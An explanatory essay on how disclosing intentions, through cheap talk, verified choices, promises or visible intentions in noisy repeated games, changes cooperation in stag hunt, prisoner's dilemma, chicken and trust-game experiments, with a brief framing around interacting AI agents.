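# When revealing an agent's intentions increases cooperation

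## What can be revealed, and why the game matters

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Game theorists call such a situation a game and the parties players. Players can be people, firms or computer programs. A player often has to choose without knowing what its counterpart intends. An intention here is the action an agent means to take. It differs from the action that results, because people change their minds and make mistakes. It also differs from the goal behind it. For example, two drivers may both intend to turn left, one to get home and the other to get to work.

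Cooperation means choosing the action that makes the parties jointly better off, even when another action would benefit the chooser more. People who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator may hold back because they fear their counterpart will not cooperate. Seeing the counterpart's intention can remove that fear, but it can also enable exploitation, which means using knowledge of a counterpart to gain at their expense.

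AI agents that interact face the same problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Private information can lead to either. The paper lists mutual transparency as one research direction for building trust between agents.

### Five things an agent can disclose

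Suppose Ana and Ben must each decide whether to put a weekend's work into a shared project, without seeing the other's choice. Ana can reveal her intentions to Ben in five ways, some of which would make it much easier to mislead him than others.

The simplest way to reveal an intention is to announce an action, such as "I'll do my half." This is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as a costless, non-binding message that the listener cannot verify. Ana can say it without meaning it. A promise without outside enforcement also counts as cheap talk, although people may dislike breaking one.

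With a verified intention, Ana enters her choice and an experimenter or a computer system shows it to Ben, so she cannot misreport it. The choice doesn't necessarily reveal her character, since she may make it because she knows Ben will see it. Her action may also differ from the choice Ben saw if she can still change her mind or if something goes wrong in carrying it out.

Ben might instead watch how Ana decides, including how long she hesitates, where she looks, and whether she checks what she would earn by staying at home. The equivalent for a language model is its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. The process of deciding is harder to fake than a statement, but Ana can still fake it if she knows she is being watched, and a reasoning trace may omit some of what shaped the model's choice.

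Ana could also disclose her values (what she cares about) or her limits (the worst terms she would accept) and leave Ben to work out what she will do. Without verification, she can fake these as easily as an announcement, and she often has a reason to. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an employer who wants to put able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one. If both kinds of applicant want the demanding job, they will all claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. Bargainers' claims about their limits have much the same problem.

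Finally, Ana can hand the decision to a rule, such as "work if Ben's rule works", and let Ben read it. If he can check that the rule he reads is the one that will run, she cannot fake her intention. Computer programs make such arrangements practical, and game theorists study them as program equilibrium.

Even when nobody could fake a disclosure, its effect on cooperation depends on what the counterpart stands to gain from knowing, as the three small games below show. In the tables, Ana's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

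### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let p be the probability Ana assigns to Ben hunting stag. Hunting stag then earns her 4p on average, and hunting hare earns her 3 for certain, so she does better with the stag when p is above 3/4. At p = 0.6 she hunts hare, although both she and Ben would prefer to hunt stag together. If Ben can credibly tell her that he will hunt stag, and p rises to 0.9, hunting stag earns her 3.6 on average, so she joins him without any change in either hunter's preferences.

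Farrell and Rabin propose two tests of whether such a message is credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but whether it is self-signaling depends on the payoffs. In the table above, a hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so she gains nothing by lying. The game theorist Robert Aumann changed the payoffs so that hunting stag together pays 9 each, while a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt hare. Each hunter then wants the other to hunt stag whatever she herself intends, so she wants her message believed even when it is false. Aumann concluded that the message conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful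 but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

They were right, at least in the laboratory. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), students in Barcelona played stag hunts of Aumann's kind for ten rounds with changing partners. One player in each pair first marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play" with one of the two actions and showed it to the other. Both players chose the efficient action in 86% of pairings with the slip and 16% without it. The message worked about equally well in all three versions of the payoffs, although the probability of the partner choosing stag that made stag worthwhile ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths. Without messages, cooperation declined over the rounds.

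### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana cares only about her own payoff and believes Ben will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive whatever she believes about Ben. Her gain from defecting grows as she becomes more confident that he will cooperate, from 1 if she is sure he will defect to 2 if she is sure he will cooperate. "I will cooperate" also fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, since the speaker wants the listener to believe it whether or not it is true, and has no reason to cooperate once the listener believes it.

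Many people do not play this way. Farrell and Rabin note that, when stakes are moderate, experimental subjects tend to treat the dilemma as a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player does and not otherwise. Such people are conditional cooperators. Gächter also uses the term for people willing to pay into a common fund only if others do.

A small change to the payoffs captures the idea. Suppose Ana suffers a cost k, in guilt or discomfort, whenever she defects on someone who cooperated. Defecting is now worth (5 − k)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

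3p ≥ 1 + (4 − k)p, which rearranges to p ≥ 1/(k − 1).

The condition can hold only if k is 2 or more, and at exactly 2 Ana must be certain that Ben will cooperate. When k = 3, the threshold is one half. If she believes that Ben will cooperate with probability 0.4, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.4, so she defects. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.9, so she cooperates. With k = 3 her dilemma has in effect become a stag hunt, and information about Ben matters to her as it would to a hunter. The formula leaves out any loss she feels from being exploited when she cooperates and Ben defects. If that loss is also 1, the threshold for k = 3 rises from one half to two-thirds.

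Truthful disclosure can therefore also lower cooperation. Suppose 60% of possible counterparts intend to cooperate, and Ana, with k = 3, knows this share but not which kind she has met. She cooperates with everyone. If she learns each counterpart's intention and their plans don't change, she cooperates with only 60% of them. If the share is 40% instead, she starts out too suspicious to cooperate with anyone, and disclosure raises her cooperation rate from zero to 40%.

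The number of people with a large enough k has to be measured by experiment, and two experiments with announced actions produced very different results. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, ran all three games with students in Pittsburgh, each player meeting a new opponent every round. In the dilemma, cooperation was 22% without messages and 40% when one player in each pair could announce an action. Receivers cooperated 50% of the time after a cooperative message and 16% of the time after a message announcing defection. Yet only about half of those who announced cooperation followed through. Given that rate, a receiver could expect about 61 points from defecting and 41 from cooperating, so the half who cooperated gave up a third of their expected earnings. They seem much more likely to have been cooperating conditionally than misjudging the odds.

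Charness's students coordinated well in the stag hunt but rarely cooperated in the dilemma, although they used the same kind of paper slip to send messages. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative. He ran no dilemma without messages, so the slip may have had a small effect, but it clearly did not produce much cooperation. The payoffs probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Defecting on a cooperator gained a player 10 points in Pittsburgh (80 instead of 70) and 30 in Barcelona (120 instead of 90). Someone willing to give up at most 15 points to avoid exploiting a cooperator would return cooperation she was sure of in Pittsburgh but not in Barcelona. The students and the medium also differed, so we can't be confident that the payoffs explain the whole gap.

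### Chicken

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Economists also call it the hawk-dove game.

| | Ben yields | Ben presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Ana presses on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Yielding counts as the cooperative choice because it always leaves the counterpart better off. If Ben believes that Ana will yield with probability p, pressing on is worth 5p to him and yielding is worth 1 + 2p, so he presses on whenever p is above 1/3. If Ana reveals that she will yield, Ben presses on to get 5 instead of 3, and she gets 1. If she credibly reveals that she will press on, he yields, because 1 is better than 0. Ana therefore does better by revealing that she will press on than by revealing that she will yield.

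Ana's candour may still benefit the pair. Suppose neither player knows anything about the other and each yields with probability 1/3, at which yielding and pressing on have the same expected payoff. They crash in four cases out of nine and average 5/3 each. When Ana reveals that she will yield and Ben presses on, their combined payoff rises from 10/3 to 6. Ben's own payoff rises by more than that increase, so Ana is worse off than if she had kept quiet.

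Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, asked 94 students in Bari whether they would yield or press on against each possible move. Two players who yielded split a sum equally, a player who pressed on against one who yielded took three-quarters of it, and two who pressed on got nothing. Against a player who yielded, 61% chose to press on or leaned that way. Against one who pressed on, 83% chose to yield or leaned that way. Only 5% matched the other player's move, while 30% yielded in both cases. Reciprocity may have been rare partly because yielding to someone who yields doesn't increase the pair's total in this game, whereas returning cooperation in a dilemma does.

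Duffy and Feltovich's results point the other way, but only weakly. Their receivers yielded 62% of the time after a "yield" message and 30% after a message announcing the opposite, whereas a player out for money should have done the reverse. The difference was not statistically significant, and the messages predicted behavior very poorly. Of the players who announced yielding, 62% did yield, but so did 57% of those who announced pressing on, so receivers had little knowledge to exploit. Overall, messages raised the rate of yielding only from 54% to 56%. The Bari figures are the better guide to what happens when the counterpart really knows an agent's intentions.

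### What decides the effect

The effect of any disclosure depends first on whether the counterpart believes it, and belief can depend on details that look trivial. In a further version of his stag hunt, Charness had senders fix their action before they wrote the message, and everyone knew this. The message could then influence only the receiver's action, and the share of efficient outcomes fell from 86% to 38%. Some groups cooperated in every round, while others stopped almost entirely.

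Signalling an intention is more effective when the agent has a record of acting on its signals. In *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation*, Landes, Howe and Kashima (2021) told online participants that a cartoon face reproduced the eye movements of a partner choosing between a stag and a hare. In fact, the researchers had generated the movements. In one experiment, participants also saw how the partner had supposedly behaved in seven earlier games. Unreliable partners had looked at the stag five to seven times but chosen it at most three times. Participants responded more strongly to a glance at the stag when the partner's record was good, but some still followed the eyes of unreliable partners. In another experiment, some followed the eye movements even after reading that an equipment fault had made them meaningless.

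Disclosing an intention to cooperate increases cooperation only if the counterpart believes the disclosure and wants to reciprocate. Landes and colleagues used two sets of payoffs, one a prisoner's dilemma and the other a stag hunt in which cooperating was the better choice once the chance that the other player would cooperate reached 3/4. A glance at the stag raised cooperation under both, but in the first experiment and its replication the effect was stronger in the stag hunt, where wanting to reciprocate takes no generosity.

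It also matters whether the counterpart can use the knowledge against the discloser. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling analyzed every symmetric game with two players and two actions, assuming inexperienced players who reason only a few steps ahead. Letting one player announce an intention never made coordination less likely, but it lowered average payoffs in some games. Letting both players announce helped in some games and did harm in others. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström had experimental subjects play eight such one-off games. Senders used their messages both to coordinate and to deceive, and the messages changed what receivers believed and did.

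## Promises before a single interaction

People cooperate much more when they can talk first. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates from experiments on social dilemmas (the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups) and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If willingness to cooperate follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46), and communication helped more in larger groups. In repeated dilemmas, whether people talked before or during play made no significant difference. *Institutions and cooperation*, a newer meta-analysis of six decades of experiments with almost 230,000 participants, examined nine features of dilemmas and found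 that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most.

These averages include the effects of everything people do when they talk, such as joking, explaining the payoffs and judging each other. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of promises in a simpler setting, with one message, one decision and no second meeting.

### A trust game with a hidden choice

In a trust game, one player makes herself vulnerable and the other decides whether to reward or betray her. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) designed one to resemble hiring somebody whose effort the employer can't observe. In their game, Ana decides whether to go in or stay out. If she goes in, Ben decides whether to roll a die on her behalf.

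| | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays out** | $5 | $5 |
| **Ana goes in, Ben doesn't roll** | $0 | $14 |
| **Ana goes in, Ben rolls 2 to 6** | $12 | $10 |
| **Ana goes in, Ben rolls 1** | $0 | $10 |

Rolling costs Ben $4 and earns Ana $10 on average, so it is the cooperative choice. If Ana ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether Ben chose not to roll or rolled a 1. If Ben cares only about money, he never rolls, and if Ana knows this, she stays out. His promise to roll shouldn't change anything, since it is neither self-committing nor self-signaling.

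Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played the game once, with anonymous partners on the other side of a classroom. In some sessions, each second mover (Ben's role) could write any message on a sheet of paper, which the experimenters carried to the first mover (Ana's role) before she chose. In other sessions, the first mover wrote the message, or nobody did. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players got $7 if the first mover stayed out, which made trusting less attractive. Second movers chose without knowing whether their partner had gone in, so the researchers got a decision from all of them.

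| | First movers who went in | Second movers who rolled | Pairs in which both happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 for staying out, no messages** | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| **$5, second mover writes** | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| **$5, first mover writes** | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| **$7 for staying out, no messages** | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| **$7, second mover writes** | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from second movers raised both trust and cooperation, whether staying out paid $5 or $7. Messages from first movers had no significant effect on either.

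Of the 91 second movers who could write, 48 made a promise, counting any statement that they intended to roll. Promisers rolled 79% of the time and the others 33%. First movers went in 79% of the time after a promise and 37% of the time otherwise. They were right to pay attention to promises, because going in after one was worth $7.50 on average when staying out paid $5, and $8.33 when staying out paid $7. Some promisers did not roll, including a student who wrote "You have my word" and then kept the $14.

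Some of the gap between people who promised and people who didn't is probably sorting, because a person who already means to roll has good reason to say so. But sorting can't explain the whole effect. Across the $5 and $7 versions, second movers rolled 34% of the time when nobody could write and 57% of the time when they could. If the messages had only helped cooperative people identify themselves, the overall rate would not have changed.

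### Guilt or commitment

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, the idea that people feel bad when they give someone less than that person expected. Ben's choice then depends on his second-order belief, meaning his belief about what Ana believes.

Let q be the probability that, in Ben's opinion, Ana attaches to his rolling. He thinks she expects 10q dollars. If he doesn't roll she gets nothing, so he disappoints her by 10q. Let g be his sensitivity to guilt, in dollars of discomfort per dollar of disappointment. Keeping the money is then worth 14 − 10gq to him and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls when

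10gq > 4, or gq > 0.4.

Suppose g is 0.6. If Ben thinks Ana puts the chance that he will roll at 50%, his guilt comes to $3, so keeping the money is worth $11 to him and he keeps it. If he has promised to roll and thinks she now puts the chance at 80%, his guilt comes to $4.80, so keeping the money is worth only $9.20 and he rolls. Ana can work this out too, which gives her a reason to believe the promise. When g is 0.4 or less, no promise will make him roll.

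Theories that people care about how money is divided can't explain why messages matter, because a message doesn't change the division. A desire to repay kindness predicts, if anything, the wrong result, because if Ana trusts Ben's promise and expects to profit by going in, she is not doing him much of a favor, and he has less kindness to repay.

The simpler rival explanation, the commitment account, is that people value keeping their word for its own sake, whatever the other person expected. Ben rolls after a promise if keeping his word is worth more than $4 to him, even if he thinks Ana never believed him.

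To test guilt aversion, Charness and Dufwenberg had to measure beliefs. After everyone had chosen, they asked first movers to guess what share of second movers had rolled. They asked second movers to guess the average guess of the first movers who had gone in. Anyone whose guess was within five percentage points earned $5. In all five versions of the experiment, second movers who rolled thought first movers expected more of them. In the $5 game with messages from second movers, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. Promises also went with modestly higher expectations. First movers who had received a promise put the share of rollers at 64%, compared with 51% for those who had not.

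Guilt aversion predicts this result, but the result isn't strong evidence for it. Someone who has decided to roll for other reasons may assume that others expected it. The decision would then cause the belief rather than result from it, and Charness and Dufwenberg accept that their design can't rule this out. A promise also changes both what Ben has said and what Ana expects, so a proper test has to change one without the other.

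### Keeping somebody else's promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this with pairs of students in Jena, Germany. The students exchanged short messages before they knew which of them would decide about the money, and most promised to roll if chosen. The computer then picked one of the two as the decider, who had the same options as Ben but in euros. The other player had no decision to make. In half of the pairs, Vanberg swapped the recipient for one from another pair. The deciders learned about the swap and could read what the new recipient's former partner had written. Recipients never learned whether they had been swapped, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to be hopeful either way.

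If people keep promises to avoid disappointing the recipient, they should treat anyone who has received a promise equally well, whoever made it, but if they care about keeping their own word, they should treat their own partner better. Vanberg's deciders rolled 73% of the time for a recipient they had promised and 54% of the time for a recipient whom someone else had promised, as the second explanation predicts, although they thought the two expected nearly the same. Deciders who met a new recipient knew that she expected more if she had received a promise, but they rolled hardly more often for her than for a recipient who had not.

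This result seems to strongly support commitment, but *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) repeated the swap in a setting closer to the original and got the opposite result. The 226 participants, all students in Rome, knew their roles from the start. Only the second mover could write, and the first mover chose whether to go in before any swap. The table compares promisers in the two experiments. The beliefs are what deciders thought their counterpart expected, from 0 (certain the decider would not roll) to 1 (certain the decider would).

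| Promiser decides about | Rolled, Vanberg | Belief, Vanberg | Rolled, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues | Belief, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the person they promised** | 73% | 0.80 | 74% | 0.70 |
| **someone with another player's promise** | 54% | 0.76 | 70% | 0.67 |
| **someone with no promise** | 52% | 0.62 | 59% | 0.54 |

In Rome, promisers kept other people's promises almost as often as their own, and they rolled significantly less often for a counterpart who had received no promise. A gap as wide as Vanberg's 19 points would probably have shown up, but the 4-point gap between the top two rows doesn't rule out a smaller effect of having made the promise oneself.

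Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think that Vanberg measured the effect of a deal rather than a one-sided promise. His students wrote back and forth, and either of them might have ended up with the money. Two people who each promise to roll have in effect struck a deal, which may feel more binding than a promise made by only one of them. That is plausible, but it could also matter that every counterpart in Rome had just taken a risk by going in, whereas the recipients in Jena had done nothing. Students in Rome may have felt that they owed something to anyone who had trusted a second mover.

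Expectations don't fully explain the Roman data either. Second movers who had made no promise rolled only 29% to 39% of the time, whatever their counterpart had read. Promisers facing someone who had received no promise rolled 59% of the time, although both groups believed their counterparts expected about the same of them (0.55 to 0.59 for non-promisers, 0.54 for promisers). Either promisers are more cooperative people to begin with, or having promised anybody leaves them with some sense of obligation.

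### Changing what the promisee expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2014), in *Promises and Expectations*, kept the pairs intact and changed the expectations instead. They compare the situation to that of a merchant who promises to ship goods through a canal that political trouble may close. After the buyer decides to rely on the promise, both learn how likely the canal is to be open. If it is open, the merchant can still choose whether to ship, and not shipping will disappoint a hopeful buyer more than one who no longer expected the goods.

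In the laboratory version, 280 students in Los Angeles played eight rounds with changing partners. The promiser could write a message, and the recipient could leave with $2 or stay. If the recipient stayed, the chance that the promiser would be able to pay anything was either 5/6 or 1/6. For each of these chances, promisers stated how much they would give if they were able to pay. They could give up to $12, and giving the full $12 cost them $4.

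Promisers thought that recipients expected $7.18 when payment was likely to be possible and $1.28 when it was not. They gave $7.08 in the first case and $6.48 in the second. The difference is statistically significant and supports guilt aversion, but an extra dollar of expectation increased giving by only about ten cents. Promisers also chose for both cases side by side, which may have prompted some to give different amounts when they would otherwise have given the same. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated the guilt sensitivity of 104 participants and found that slightly under half had none, while about a quarter gave as much as they thought the recipient expected.

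Participants who had made no promise did not give significantly more when expectations were higher. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people respond to someone's expectations only when their own promise to that person created them. They point out that an earlier experiment found no effect when researchers told second movers what their partners expected, and that nobody in that experiment had made a promise. Their rule would also explain Vanberg's result, but it doesn't fit the later findings from Rome, where promisers did respond to expectations that somebody else had raised.

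### Promises that never arrive

If people care about keeping their word for its own sake, a promise should bind them even when nobody hears it. In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) had 108 pairs of students in Tilburg play the original trust game, but replaced half of the second movers' messages with blank sheets. Second movers learned whether their message had been delivered before they made their choice. Among those whose message was not delivered, 39% of those who had written a promise cooperated, compared with 11% of the others. They concluded that a promise commits the person who makes it even if the other person never sees it.

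They later changed their minds. For the published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), they added sessions in which second movers could write messages but could not make promises. Average cooperation did not fall. On this evidence, promises don't make people more trustworthy, and cooperative people are just more likely to make them. The effect that both explanations were meant to account for seems not to have existed, at least in Tilburg.

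The original data already contained a hint of this. Delivering the message raised the rate of rolling from 39% to 59% among promisers, but also from 11% to 45% among people who had promised nothing. Ismayilov and Potters suggested that people feel less distant from a stranger when they send that stranger something they have written. The groups were small (the 11% is two people out of 18), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

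In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018) also varied whether promises were delivered, and likewise found that only delivered promises had an effect. In a second experiment, some promises reached the other player only after she had decided whether to trust. These late promises still influenced the people who had made them, though less than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have won anyone's trust, so the promisers were not acting only to reciprocate trust that their promises had won.

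I would not read these results as a victory for guilt aversion, because a promise that arrives does more than raise expectations.

It also means that the promiser has now given his word to somebody. Together with the Jena and Rome experiments, they suggest that both motives exist and that their strength depends on the setting. There is least support for the idea that people will keep a promise nobody has heard.

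### Being watched, and being able to repeat the result

Promisers might also behave well because the experimenter could find out what they did. Under the usual procedure, participants don't learn each other's identity, but whoever pays them can connect choices with people. In a double-blind procedure, the experimenters can't do so either. Deck and colleagues first reported a double-blind version of the trust game in 2011, in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*. Their data were statistically indistinguishable from Charness and Dufwenberg's, which suggested that the experimenter's ability to identify participants didn't affect how they behaved.

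The final study, *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation* (Deck, Servátka and Tucker, 2013), compared games with and without messages under both the double-blind and the ordinary procedure. Anonymity made no difference to overall cooperation, so being watched still doesn't look like the explanation. Less reassuringly, messages made no detectable difference either, even under the ordinary procedure, where Charness and Dufwenberg had found a large effect.

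Other replications did find that communication increases cooperation. Vanberg's main experiment depended on talking having an effect in his game, so he tested this in separate sessions without swaps, where talking raised the rate of rolling from 51% to 74%. *The Persistent Power of Promises* (Ederer and Schneider, 2018) reports a large trust experiment run partly in the laboratory and partly online. Communication, mostly promises, raised cooperation, trust and trustworthiness by about 50%, even when three weeks passed between the messages and the choices. The effect of free-form messages therefore seems real, but a single experiment of ordinary size can easily miss it.

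### A promise in somebody else's words

Charness and Dufwenberg had let people write whatever they wanted. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), they instead gave each of 48 second movers two sheets of paper, one that read "I promise to choose Roll" and one that was blank. The second mover put one of them in an envelope for the first mover. The rest of the $5 game was the same.

The printed promise had very little effect. First movers went in 52% of the time, compared with 56% without messages and 74% with free-form messages. Second movers rolled 58% of the time, which doesn't differ significantly from either the 44% without messages or the 67% with free-form ones. Both players cooperated in 29% of pairs, compared with 50% with free-form messages and the roughly 25% that random pairing would have produced without messages.

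The main difference was in how first movers reacted. After a promise in the second mover's own words, 92% of first movers went in, compared with 56% after a printed promise. Those who received a printed promise estimated that 50% of second movers would roll, close to the 48% estimated by those who received a blank sheet. They were somewhat too suspicious, since 61% of the people who sent the printed promise kept it, and going in was worth about $6.10 on average.

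A fixed cost of lying can't easily explain this pattern, because a lie on a printed sheet is as much a lie as a handwritten one. Guilt aversion can explain it if printed promises don't raise expectations, because then breaking one disappoints nobody. But the theory doesn't predict which words will raise expectations, so it would also have been consistent with the opposite result. The comparison is also imperfect because the instructions for the printed version stated that the promise was not binding, whereas in the earlier sessions the experimenters had usually explained this only when asked.

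Free-form messages probably add several things, including information about the sender. When second movers only had to choose a sheet, 85% promised, so a promise was weak evidence about its sender. When they had to think of promising themselves, 57% did. Many of their messages also explained why going in and rolling would leave both players better off, which showed that the writer understood the game, and some were friendly or funny. Charness and Dufwenberg cite other experiments in which words worked better than exchanging numbers or ticking a box on a form, and they conclude that a promiser has to sound sincere.

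Scarcity can't be the only explanation, however. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) let first movers ask for a promise. Most did, and almost every second mover then made one. First movers trusted these promises more than volunteered ones, although second movers were no more likely to keep them.

Printed messages do increase cooperation when the players' interests agree. The paper slips in Charness's stag hunt were just as impersonal, yet Charness and Dufwenberg note that players chose the stag 94% of the time after a message announcing that choice, compared with 35% without messages. A stag hunter only needs to know what the other player will do, whereas Ana in the trust game also needs a reason to think that Ben will pass up $4.

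### More optimistic and more certain

In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* (Bruttel and Petrishcheva, 2024), 144 participants in Potsdam played a prisoner's dilemma once in silence and then once with a new partner after a five-minute chat. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Cooperation rose from 44% to 64%.

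Before each game, and again after the chat, participants predicted whether their partner would cooperate and marked how sure they were on a scale from "blind guess" to "absolutely sure". In the silent game, 56% predicted cooperation. When participants knew they were going to chat, this rose to 76% before the chat and 86% after it. Average certainty rose from 70% to 77% and then to 89%. Much of the optimism therefore came from the prospect of talking, while most of the gain in certainty came from the conversation.

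Greater certainty doesn't imply greater accuracy. After choosing, participants also stated the probability that their partner had cooperated, and the average answer was 79%, well above the 64% who had. Certainty is also hard to separate from optimism when the question has only two answers, because someone who becomes surer that a partner will cooperate also becomes more optimistic. Bruttel and Petrishcheva converted the two-part answers into probabilities, which averaged 83%. They treat the 4-point excess over the direct answer as the minimum effect of certainty. This is weak evidence, since the difference might come from the wording or timing of the questions.

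Their model does show why certainty could matter separately. Each player has some risk of defecting, and a chat gives the partner a noisy impression of that risk. The partner then averages the typical risk and this impression, weighting each by its precision. Suppose the typical risk is 50%, the chat suggests 20%, and Ana cooperates only if her estimate is below 30%. If she considers the chat as informative as her general knowledge of people, her estimate is 35% and she defects. If she considers it three times as informative, her estimate is 27.5% and she cooperates. When the chat goes badly, a more precise impression makes her less likely to cooperate, because it pulls her estimate further above the typical risk.

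The data partly support this. After the chat, optimists who were more certain cooperated more. In the silent game, certainty made no difference to how much optimists cooperated, but pessimists who were more certain cooperated less. Bruttel and Petrishcheva suspect that confidence in a partner's cooperation leads people to reciprocate only if they care about the partner, and that talking makes them care.

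The chats turned 21 pessimists into optimists and 7 optimists into pessimists. When people became or stayed optimistic, their partners had typically written that both should cooperate and confirmed that they would. The partners of people who lost their optimism wrote more about defecting or answered with little more than "ok".

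## Announced and verified intentions when actions can misfire

People who deal with each other repeatedly have more than promises to rely on, because someone who cheats today can lose the other person's cooperation tomorrow. This gives even a selfish person a reason to cooperate. But the threat works badly when actions sometimes misfire. A supplier may ship a parcel on time and it goes missing, or a friend may set out for dinner and the train breaks down. The person waiting sees only that the parcel or the friend didn't arrive, and can't tell whether the cause was an accident or a betrayal. Economists call such random errors noise.

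### How one accident spreads

Suppose Ana and Ben play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 2 points, and the other player gains 3. After each round the game continues with probability 7/8, so it lasts eight rounds on average. A computer reverses each choice with probability 1/8. Both players use tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move, after any reversal. In round 1, Ana chooses to cooperate, but the computer changes her move to defection.

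| Round | Ana chooses | Ana's move comes out as | Ben chooses | Ben's move comes out as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| **2** | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| **3** | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| **4** | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

Without the accident, each would have earned 1 point a round. After it, each alternates between 3 and −2 points, averaging half a point a round, until another accident changes the pattern. The next one is likely to come soon, since at least one of the two choices misfires in 23% of rounds.

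If Ben can see what Ana chose, he knows that she meant to cooperate, and he cooperates in round 2. He still loses 3 points in round 1 because of the accident, but it has no further consequences.

If he can't see Ana's choice, he has to guess whether a defection was an accident. If, before the round, he gave probability q to her choosing cooperation, the probability that a defection was an accident is q/(q + 7(1 − q)). This is 56% if q was 0.9, but only 12.5% if q was 0.5. He also can't forgive every defection, because Ana could then defect on purpose and claim it was an accident.

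Visible intentions also make it less risky to start cooperating. Suppose Ana is choosing between always defecting and a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. She believes that Ben plays Grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. If intentions are visible and Grim reacts only to them, two Grim players choose cooperation throughout and expect 7 points each (eight rounds at 7/8 of a point, allowing for errors). Always defecting against Grim earns 3.25, playing Grim against a defector earns −0.5, and two defectors earn 1 each. Grim is at least as good when

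7p − 0.5(1 − p) ≥ 3.25p + (1 − p), which gives p ≥ 2/7, or about 29%.

If intentions are hidden, the first accident ends cooperation between two Grim players, usually within a few rounds. Each expects only 3.3 points, while always defecting against Grim earns 3.5. So Ana does better by always defecting, even if she is certain that Ben plays Grim. For larger benefits, the same calculation shows how confident she must be that Ben plays Grim for cooperating to be the better choice.

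| Benefit to the other player (cost 2) | Confidence needed, intentions hidden | Confidence needed, intentions visible |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | no level is enough | 29% |
| **4** | 57% | 14% |
| **8** | 19% | 5% |

Strategies more forgiving than Grim would change these figures somewhat, but the three rows use the payoffs that experimenters have used, and they explain much of the results.

### When players can see each other's intentions

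Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, analyzed how 338 people played this game at a Harvard laboratory, with a continuation probability of 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8. With verified intentions, players learned after each round both the action their counterpart had chosen and the action that was carried out. With hidden intentions, they learned only the action that was carried out. In a third condition, there were no errors. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the counterpart either 3 or 8. Players played about ten games, changing partners after each one. The percentages below show how often they chose to cooperate in the last four games.

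| | Verified intentions | No errors | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 3, all rounds** | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| **Benefit 3, first round** | 75% | 73% | 54% |
| **Benefit 8, all rounds** | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| **Benefit 8, first round** | 86% | 83% | 76% |

Overall cooperation was significantly higher when verified intentions were visible than when intentions were hidden, at both benefit levels, and it did not differ significantly from cooperation without errors. At a benefit of 8, the first-round differences were not significant, so verification there seems to have helped mainly by sustaining cooperation once it had started.

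Rand and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to see intentions, which weakens the comparison. They took the hidden-intention results, and the error-free results for a benefit of 8, from their own earlier experiment. Each condition also had only two to four sessions. However, they recruited everyone in the same way, and a difference of 28 percentage points at the lower benefit is hard to attribute to slightly different groups of students.

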